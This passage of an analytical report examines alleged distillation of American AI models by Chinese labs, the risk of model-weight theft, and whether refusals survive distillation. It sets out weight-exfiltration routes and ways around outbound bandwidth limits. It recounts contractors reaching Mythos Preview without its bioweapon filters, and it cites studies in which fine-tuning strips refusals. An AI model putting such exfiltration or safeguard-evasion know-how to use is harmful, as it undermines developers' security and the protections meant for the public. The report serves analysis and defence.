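Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba can't be added together, because both include exchanges from May and the first days of June. They are also hard to reconcile. The figure in the June letter averages about 640,000 exchanges a day from almost 25,000 accounts, or around 1,150 per account over the whole period. The September figure averages about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million, from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to 43,000 per account over the whole period. Alibaba may have moved to fewer, busier accounts, or Anthropic may have grouped the activity differently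 the second time. Either way, the fivefold rise in exchanges isn't a reliable measure of how much the copying grew.

### Do the advisory's dates make sense?

The NSA, CISA and FBI state, based on secret evidence, that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because V3 was released in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

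DeepSeek released later versions under the same names, which partly resolves the problem. The table shows the first version of V3 or R1 released after each American model.

| American model | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
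| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The two remaining entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies probably mean small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, all released by April 2025.

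If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, every model on the list could have contributed to some version. Some came out very shortly before a DeepSeek release. For example, DeepSeek would hardly have had time to collect Sonnet 4's answers and train on them in the six days before the May update of R1, but a later V3 could have used them. The stated period is still wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 without access before their release, and the agencies don't allege that. Most likely, DeepSeek kept collecting answers into late 2025 and the agencies wrote down the wrong end date.

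Even if that explanation is right, the only models on this list available in time for DeepSeek to use in building the original R1 were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small GPT-4o. Many readers of the advisory will wrongly conclude that DeepSeek used the whole list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the December 2024 paper on V3, so any distilled data it omits must also have come from models available by then. The paper states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

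The advisory has similar slips elsewhere. The agencies accuse MiniMax of using Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, the dates would fit a later version of M2. The advisory's list of 18 models for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use. OpenAI published its weights under a license that lets anyone download the model and train on its answers.

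None of this clears the companies. It looks as though someone compiled lists of every American model that each company's staff had queried, then loosely linked those lists to the company's best-known products. Such lists could accurately record which models the staff had queried and still be poor evidence that one particular model was distilled from another.

### How the companies and Beijing responded

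DeepSeek responded to the suspicion about the original R1 in 2025, when Nature published its paper on the model. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, which may contain text written by other AI systems. The denial covers only the original R1, not what DeepSeek did with Claude afterwards.

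Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's June letter, according to The Next Web. MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI don't appear to have replied publicly in any detail to the September advisory.

After Kratsios linked Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to Fable, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the company would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would deserve a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

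The joke depends on the July 1 date, which is doubtful. Freifeld reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos models on June 12, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide. Fable must therefore have been available before June 12, and July 1 may be when access returned. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 first and used Fable's answers only in a final round of fine-tuning. Fifteen days would be tight even for that, but the extra time before June 12 makes it more believable.

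Xia's weak argument doesn't make Kratsios's accusation true. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers criticized the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. In September, Anthropic disclosed that one distillation case had involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This is consistent with what Kratsios said, but it comes from the same closed records.

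The Chinese government insisted in July that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On September 9, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the progress to China's self-reliance in science and technology, along with open cooperation. Mao also said she had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

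The commerce ministry's answer the same day was more of a defense of distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carries the statement, in which the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. Few people in the field would disagree, but the ministry didn't address the American complaint, which is about fake accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use.

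### Do American companies do the same?

The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. It named no companies, but one example is Nvidia, the American chipmaker, which reported in 2025 that it had trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1. This was authorized, since R1's license expressly allows distillation.

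In 2023 Databricks, an American data company, trained the first version of its Dolly model on about 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers had generated with a closed OpenAI model. Databricks later acknowledged that OpenAI's terms sought to prevent the use of its outputs to build competing models. For the next version, Databricks had its own employees write the examples.

So American companies have trained on rivals' outputs, sometimes on uncertain terms. Neither example involved the conduct that Anthropic and the agencies object to, which is using thousands of fraudulent accounts and trying to hide who was asking. The charge of a double standard is stronger for training data in general. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations accusing them of training on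 their work without permission.

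## How much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation?

Nobody outside the Chinese labs can quantify how much of their progress comes from distillation. American agencies call it the core of how the labs develop their models, while researchers who follow Chinese AI closely think the labs' own engineering matters more. The public evidence fits the researchers' view better, but distillation may still have helped a lot with particular skills, such as coding.

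### The case that distillation is central

The agencies' September advisory said distillation was "not merely a supplement" to the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

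The best argument for this view is based on the gap in computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Companies that far behind need some way to make up the difference. Inventing better methods or copying the leaders' methods doesn't help them much more than it helps the leaders, who can do both too. Distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, does help the poorer companies much more. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap in computing "several times" without closing it.

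That guess rests on thin evidence, as the essay admits. The Qwen students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did as well on graduate-level science questions as models with several times as much pretraining (the initial training on an enormous amount of text). On a math benchmark, they matched models with more than a hundred times as much. Because these results differ so much, neither test is a good guide to general ability.

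Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query. The documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but it may still contribute only a little to the labs' progress.

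### The case for the labs' own work

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, accepts that Chinese labs distill. But he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in their later training, he wrote in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects after Anthropic's February accusations.

His main reason is that distilled answers are most useful in fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. After that, the model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning and that distilled data mostly provides a start. A few worked examples help because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to reinforce. They aren't essential, though, since DeepSeek trained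 R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone.

DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models seem to suggest that distillation matters more, since the 32-billion-weight Qwen model did far better when trained on R1's examples than with reinforcement learning alone. Perhaps a large model can discover good reasoning by trial and error, while a small one needs examples first. The leading Chinese models are large (Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights), so R1-Zero is probably the better comparison, though its base model may have been trained on some AI-written text.

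The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a frontier model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so paying a model like Fable to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. But a lab could instead train its own reward model on a much smaller number of Fable's judgments, as DeepSeek did with V3's judgments.

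Practice tasks written by the teacher could also help, because the variety and robustness of such tasks is one of the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, according to the Zyphra essay. So the rise of reinforcement learning weakens the case for copying answers more than the case for distillation in general.

Chinese labs have ways to catch up besides distillation. Lambert and Brand think the labs' supply of chips has grown substantially through smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. The labs also have fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can spend more of their computing power on training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports another explanation from people in the field: DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, and other Chinese labs improve it with further training.

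*Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) describes distillation as a shortcut for labs that lack good data. American developers buy worked solutions from companies that hire engineers, doctors and other experts to write them. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found no comparable industry there. One team tried local suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor. Xu expects that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, since China could build such an industry fairly easily.

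Xu also thought that independent labs such as Moonshot needed distillation much more than labs inside big technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later disclosures don't fit this view well, because Alibaba has by far the highest count in them. Alibaba may have plenty of shopping data but still want more examples of good programming.

Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM models by training on their outputs, and that hasn't happened. This is convincing evidence that a lab needs other strengths as well, but we can't tell from it how far Moonshot would have got without Claude.

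### Has the gap narrowed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's data up to early August 2026. It compares the best model from each country on the day the later of the two was released.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
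|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Qwen-14B, 112.6 | 13.6 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 | 3.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.1 | 7.6 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

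SCSP gives the last pair as 163 and 158, the same gap apart from rounding. The scores are uncertain by a few points, and the ranges for Fable 5 and K3 overlap slightly. K3 scored just below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

The gap doesn't follow the alleged copying closely. It had already shrunk to 3 points by May 2024, before the campaigns began, according to the agencies, though some of that earlier progress may also have come from distillation, since training on ChatGPT's answers was common in 2023. The gap grew from 3 points in January 2025 to almost 11 in April 2026, even though Anthropic says three Chinese labs had collected 16 million exchanges by February. K3 halved the gap in July. The agencies say Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for K3,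 but K3 was also much larger than its predecessors.

SCSP, which supports action against distillation, warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove that distillation narrowed it, because benchmark scores can't separate a lab's own progress from what it gained by distilling. Likewise, the periods when the gap grew don't show that distillation had no effect, because the gap might have grown faster without it.

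Chinese labs have also caught up more on some tasks than on others, which a single score doesn't show. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first among models at building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics, it solved only about 39% of the problems. The web ranking may partly reward style, because it depends on which result people prefer, and human raters also overrated the ChatGPT imitators of 2023. Clark suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but Lambert, who is more sympathetic to the Chinese labs, also thinks their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

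### Can a model's style give away its teacher?

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its verbal habits. A method nicknamed "slop forensics" finds the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then arranges models with similar habits into something like a family tree. Epoch AI notes that the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. A cruder clue to distillation is a Chinese model that introduces itself as Claude. Lambert and Brand explain that models learn how to behave in conversation, including what to call themselves, during fine-tuning.

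These clues are decent evidence that a model trained on another model's text, or on text that resembles it, but they don't show how the lab got the text. It could have come from fraudulent accounts, purchased transcripts or web pages where people had posted a chatbot's answers. Similarities between two models' writing also don't show who copied whom. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on DeepSeek's data, and is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

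Style is an even worse measure of how much the student model gained. The 2023 imitators sounded like ChatGPT but got worse at factual questions. A lab that used Claude only to grade answers or write practice tasks might gain a lot but pick up few of its phrases. A careful distiller can also delete every mention of Claude before training.

### What the token counts allow

In its June letter, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges between Alibaba and Claude. If each exchange provided 2,000 tokens of text, or about 1,500 words, the total would be 58 billion tokens. That would be 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

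The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 for Moonshot and MiniMax, and Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The table shows how much the total depends on the number of exchanges and the tokens in each, with each total as a share of V3's pretraining data in brackets.

| Tokens per exchange | 28.8 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
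|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 billion (0.4%) | 302 billion (2%) |
| 10,000 | 288 billion (2%) | 1.5 trillion (10%) |
| 25,000 | 720 billion (5%) | 3.8 trillion (26%) |

The largest figures probably overstate the amount of new text. A coding agent typically resends the earlier conversation at every step, so its total token count includes the same files many times.

Even 3.8 trillion tokens would be a poor substitute for pretraining. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on text about almost everything people write about, while the alleged requests mostly concerned software and agents. Alibaba would still have had to collect trillions of other tokens and pay for the computing power to train on them.

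Fine-tuning needs far less data. Even the lowest estimate for Alibaba is 13 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1, and almost three times the 20 billion tokens Lambert gives for Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thought the 150 to 400 billion tokens he estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

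However, training on more answers from a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert and Brand say that the best public set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and that researchers who tried stronger teachers haven't reliably improved on it. Nobody knows why. If Chinese labs have the same trouble, Claude's answers may add little to what they could get for free from an open-weight model.

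### How could anyone measure the share?

The most direct test would fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, changing only the examples each copy learns from. Lambert and Brand suggest comparing examples from the latest Claude model with the same number from an open model two generations older. Another copy could learn from its own successful attempts, with no teacher. All the copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take new tests that none of them had trained for. The differences in their scores would show how much the teacher had added. Researchers could also measure how much extra computing power the other copies needed to match the one that learned from Claude.

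Lambert and Brand don't expect a Chinese lab to publish this experiment, because the lab would have to reveal how it got Claude's answers. Anthropic could run it on an open-weight student model without that problem.

The experiment would show how much distillation can improve a model, but not how much it improved K3 or Qwen. Working that out would require the labs' records of how much data from each teacher model they used at each training stage, and any internal comparisons of models trained with and without that data. Anthropic could help by publishing how many tokens it sent to each group of suspicious accounts, which wouldn't expose anyone's conversations.

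Cutting off the labs' access would be another test. If Xu is right, they would slow down and then recover, whereas a lasting slowdown would support the agencies' view. But in November 2026 Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so it would be hard to tell which measure had caused a slowdown.

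## Have a frontier model's weights been stolen?

As of December 5, 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. People have leaked the weights of lesser models, and an engineer stole trade secrets from Google. But Anthropic acknowledges that its defenses aren't designed to stop a skilled government, and a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret.

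### What people have taken so far

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the files spread too widely for Meta to recall them. The leak didn't require a break-in because Meta had already sent out copies. LLaMA was a strong model but not the best of its time, and it had no refusal training that the copies could lose.

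In a similar leak in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He said the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace whose copy leaked.

Hackers have stolen weights from at least one company. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, reported a break-in to its code repositories, and its image models soon circulated online. NovelAI had adapted them from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, so they were valuable to a small company but far less powerful than a frontier language model.

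The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved trade secrets rather than a model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. These documents could help a company build the machines for training a model.

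A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The US Department of Justice had presented Ding's application to a Chinese government talent program, in which Ding wrote about helping China match international computing infrastructure. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

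The seven counts of trade secret theft stood, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

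Some of Anthropic's source code also leaked, days before the company announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic rolls out cyber AI model days after source code leak*. Source code consists of the instructions programmers write, for example to train a model or run a product built on it. It doesn't include the weights, so a rival with only the code would still have to train a model.

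### The Mythos incident

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws for general release and planned to offer it only to selected companies. But a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor, and the group also used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data, Fortune (2026) reported. A person familiar with the matter said the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

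Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what is probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the API, but no weights were taken. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes.

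The difference matters because Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access, whereas someone with the weights could have kept using Mythos indefinitely and trained away its refusals. Even without the weights, the contractors avoided one system-level safeguard, because the filters meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on the route they used. They still faced whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

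### How could weights get out?

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights. Many start with a person, such as an employee who copies the file for money, to start a company, or because a foreign government has threatened their family. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that leading AI companies have started hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. In that article, the head of Strider, an intelligence company, said that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

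An outside hacker might instead steal an employee's password or exploit a software flaw, then move from machine to machine until they reach the weights. AI can now help with this. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT. Breaking into a product doesn't necessarily give a hacker the weights behind it, but it may be a useful first step.

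Attackers can also get in through suppliers. AI companies depend on contractors, cloud providers and outside software, and an attacker can look for the weakest of them. The Mythos incident began at a supplier. Cloud providers also own many of the buildings and machines where the models run, so some of their staff may be able to get close to the weights.

Someone inside a data center might copy a storage drive or tamper with a server. Encrypting the stored weights makes a copied drive useless without the key. But a chip normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so they are more exposed while the model is running. RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and developing hardware that protects them while the model is running.

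### Why the size of the file matters

A model's weights are far larger than Ding's documents. A few thousand pages of text might be 50 megabytes, which would take about seven minutes to send over a slow connection of 1 megabit per second. Sending a model's weights at that speed can take months.

American developers don't usually publish the size of their models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is a reasonable example. Developers can store each weight with more or less precision. At 4 bits per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). At 16 bits, it would be 5.6 terabytes. The table shows how long each version would take to send.

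| Connection speed | 4 bits per weight (1.4 terabytes) | 16 bits per weight (5.6 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 518 days |

A developer can therefore make theft over a network much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The model's answers need very little bandwidth. If a group of machines writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers, at around four bytes per token, the text takes up only about 0.3 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for the answers, but a thief would need months to get the whole model out. This gives the developer time to notice the transfer and stop it.

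Attackers could get around such a limit, for example by sending pieces of the file through many machines at once. Using 100 connections at 1 megabit per second each would cut the 130 days to 31 hours. The company therefore has to monitor total outgoing traffic as well as each connection.

Thieves could also compress the weights much more than a company would for normal service, because they can accept a file that takes a lot of work to unpack. Experiments have compressed models by 16 to 100 times with little damage. If the same compression worked on the 16-bit version of our example, transferring it at 1 megabit per second would take between 5 and 32 days.

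The company also needs a fast connection to move the weights itself, for example to a new data center. A thief who can imitate an approved transfer gets the same speed. The limit also doesn't stop someone from leaving with the weights on a drive.

Limiting outbound traffic is one of ten controls Anthropic uses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Others include requiring two people to approve access to weights, allowing only approved programs to run, and making staff with special cloud privileges log in again every hour. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

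### How secure are the leading developers?

RAND also proposed five security levels in 2024, and these are now the usual way to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. RAND illustrates them by the people and money available for a single operation:

| Level | Attackers that the company can probably stop | Resources for one operation |
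|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

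RAND thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would probably require help from the national security community. Other assessments that year were harsher. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found that some of the companies had very weak protection against espionage.

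*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since outsiders might miss some controls, though they might also miss some weaknesses.

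Anthropic's own account is close to the rating it disputes. In its August report, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so a company that excludes the most sophisticated ones could reasonably fall just short of it. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers it excludes.

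Reaching a higher security level would slow the companies down. Rosen thinks they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Experiments take longer when researchers can't easily use a model's weights, and a company that accepts this delay may fall behind one that doesn't.

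Model weights will probably become harder to protect. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than companies' security as AI models get better at hacking. It also expects that blocking other ways to obtain a model's abilities, including distillation, will make stealing the weights more attractive. A company that blocks distillation without improving its security could therefore end up with stolen weights, which is a worse problem.

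### How much does the lack of public cases tell us?

If a hobbyist or a criminal group had stolen a frontier model, we would probably know. The LLaMA, NovelAI and Miqu leaks became public quickly because someone posted the files. A criminal group might demand a ransom or look for buyers, and either could attract attention.

A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. It could run the model on its own machines, where the developer couldn't see it, and announcing the theft would invite sanctions and tighter security. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) compares this to the Second World War, when German commanders kept using the Enigma machine without knowing that Britain was reading their messages.

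The developer might not know about the theft either. Ding started uploading Google's files in May 2022, according to the indictment, and Google didn't discover most of the theft until around the end of 2023. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission, several weeks after the route opened. Copying a file as large as a model's weights should be easier to notice than either of these, but only if the company is monitoring the right connection.

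Even a company that discovers a break-in may not announce it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, partly because the hacker hadn't taken customer data.

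Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose we start by putting the chance that criminals have stolen a leading model at 20%, and think there is a 90% chance we'd have heard if they had. Hearing nothing should lower our estimate to about 2%. If we also start at 20% for theft by a state, but think there is only a 20% chance we'd have heard, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 17%.

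The distillation campaigns suggest that the accused labs don't have the weights of the models they were querying, and they are better evidence of this than the absence of reported thefts. If Alibaba had Claude's weights, it would have little reason to collect 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts, since it could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, with the full reasoning. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies, which might keep a stolen model for hacking or analysis and never give it to a company. A lab might also have the weights of an older model and still want answers from the latest one.

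## Do a model's refusals survive distillation?

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies give their own models. The post didn't describe any test of this, but the claim is plausible. The accused labs wanted Claude's skill at coding, tool use and reasoning, so the answers they collected would contain few refusals, and they could delete any they got. Anthropic's filters and monitoring run on its own machines, so training on Claude's answers wouldn't copy them. If a student model already refused harmful requests, training it on millions of helpful answers might make it refuse less.

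Researchers have tested most of this argument on open-weight models, most of them small. It largely holds up, but the same experiments show that developers can usually make the student refuse, at little cost, if they want it to.

### What the collected answers leave out

Distillation data often contains almost nothing to refuse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a public collection of distilled reasoning traces. About 55% involved math and 31% code. A keyword search for dangerous subjects flagged only 146 examples, and nearly all mentioned the poison ricin in ordinary science questions.

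A student model has trouble learning to refuse if its training examples never call for a refusal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behavior, while students trained to match the teachers' output probabilities could pick up substantially more. API customers mostly get text, so this supports Anthropic's argument, although refusing in response to an artificial trigger is a much narrower behavior than a general reluctance to help with weapons.

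DeepSeek's R1 is protected partly by a risk control system that is separate from its weights. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety as moderate without that system, similar to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better with it. A model distilled from R1 could inherit at most the moderate safety built into R1's weights.

### How R1's students compare with R1

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and its six students on about 300 requests from StrongReject, a test made up of requests that a model should refuse. R1 responded safely to 84.7% of them. The students responded safely to between 19.2% and 55.3%, with the smallest doing worst.

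Five of the six students started from models that hadn't been through the usual chat and safety training. They had few refusals to lose and learned only some of R1's, which makes it look as though distillation destroyed most of R1's refusals. DeepSeek built the sixth student, which has 70 billion weights, from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares that student with the original Llama. The table shows how often each model behaved safely.

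| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model after training on R1's answers | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Instructions to carry out a phishing scam | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama became less safe on all four tests, but R1 itself scored below the original Llama on all four, so even a perfect imitation of R1 would have been less safe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1 hadn't had extensive safety training. Claude has had much more, so the results for R1's students don't show what would happen to a student of Claude.

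The size of the loss also depends on the test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), models distilled from R1 scored only 1.3 and 4.9 points lower than their starting models on two measures of refusal. Distillation can improve some kinds of safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that a distilled model leaked private information in about 50% of one set of attacks, compared with 97% for an ordinary chat model.

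### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals the most. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes some of the weights that refusals depend on, so the model partly loses its tendency to refuse.

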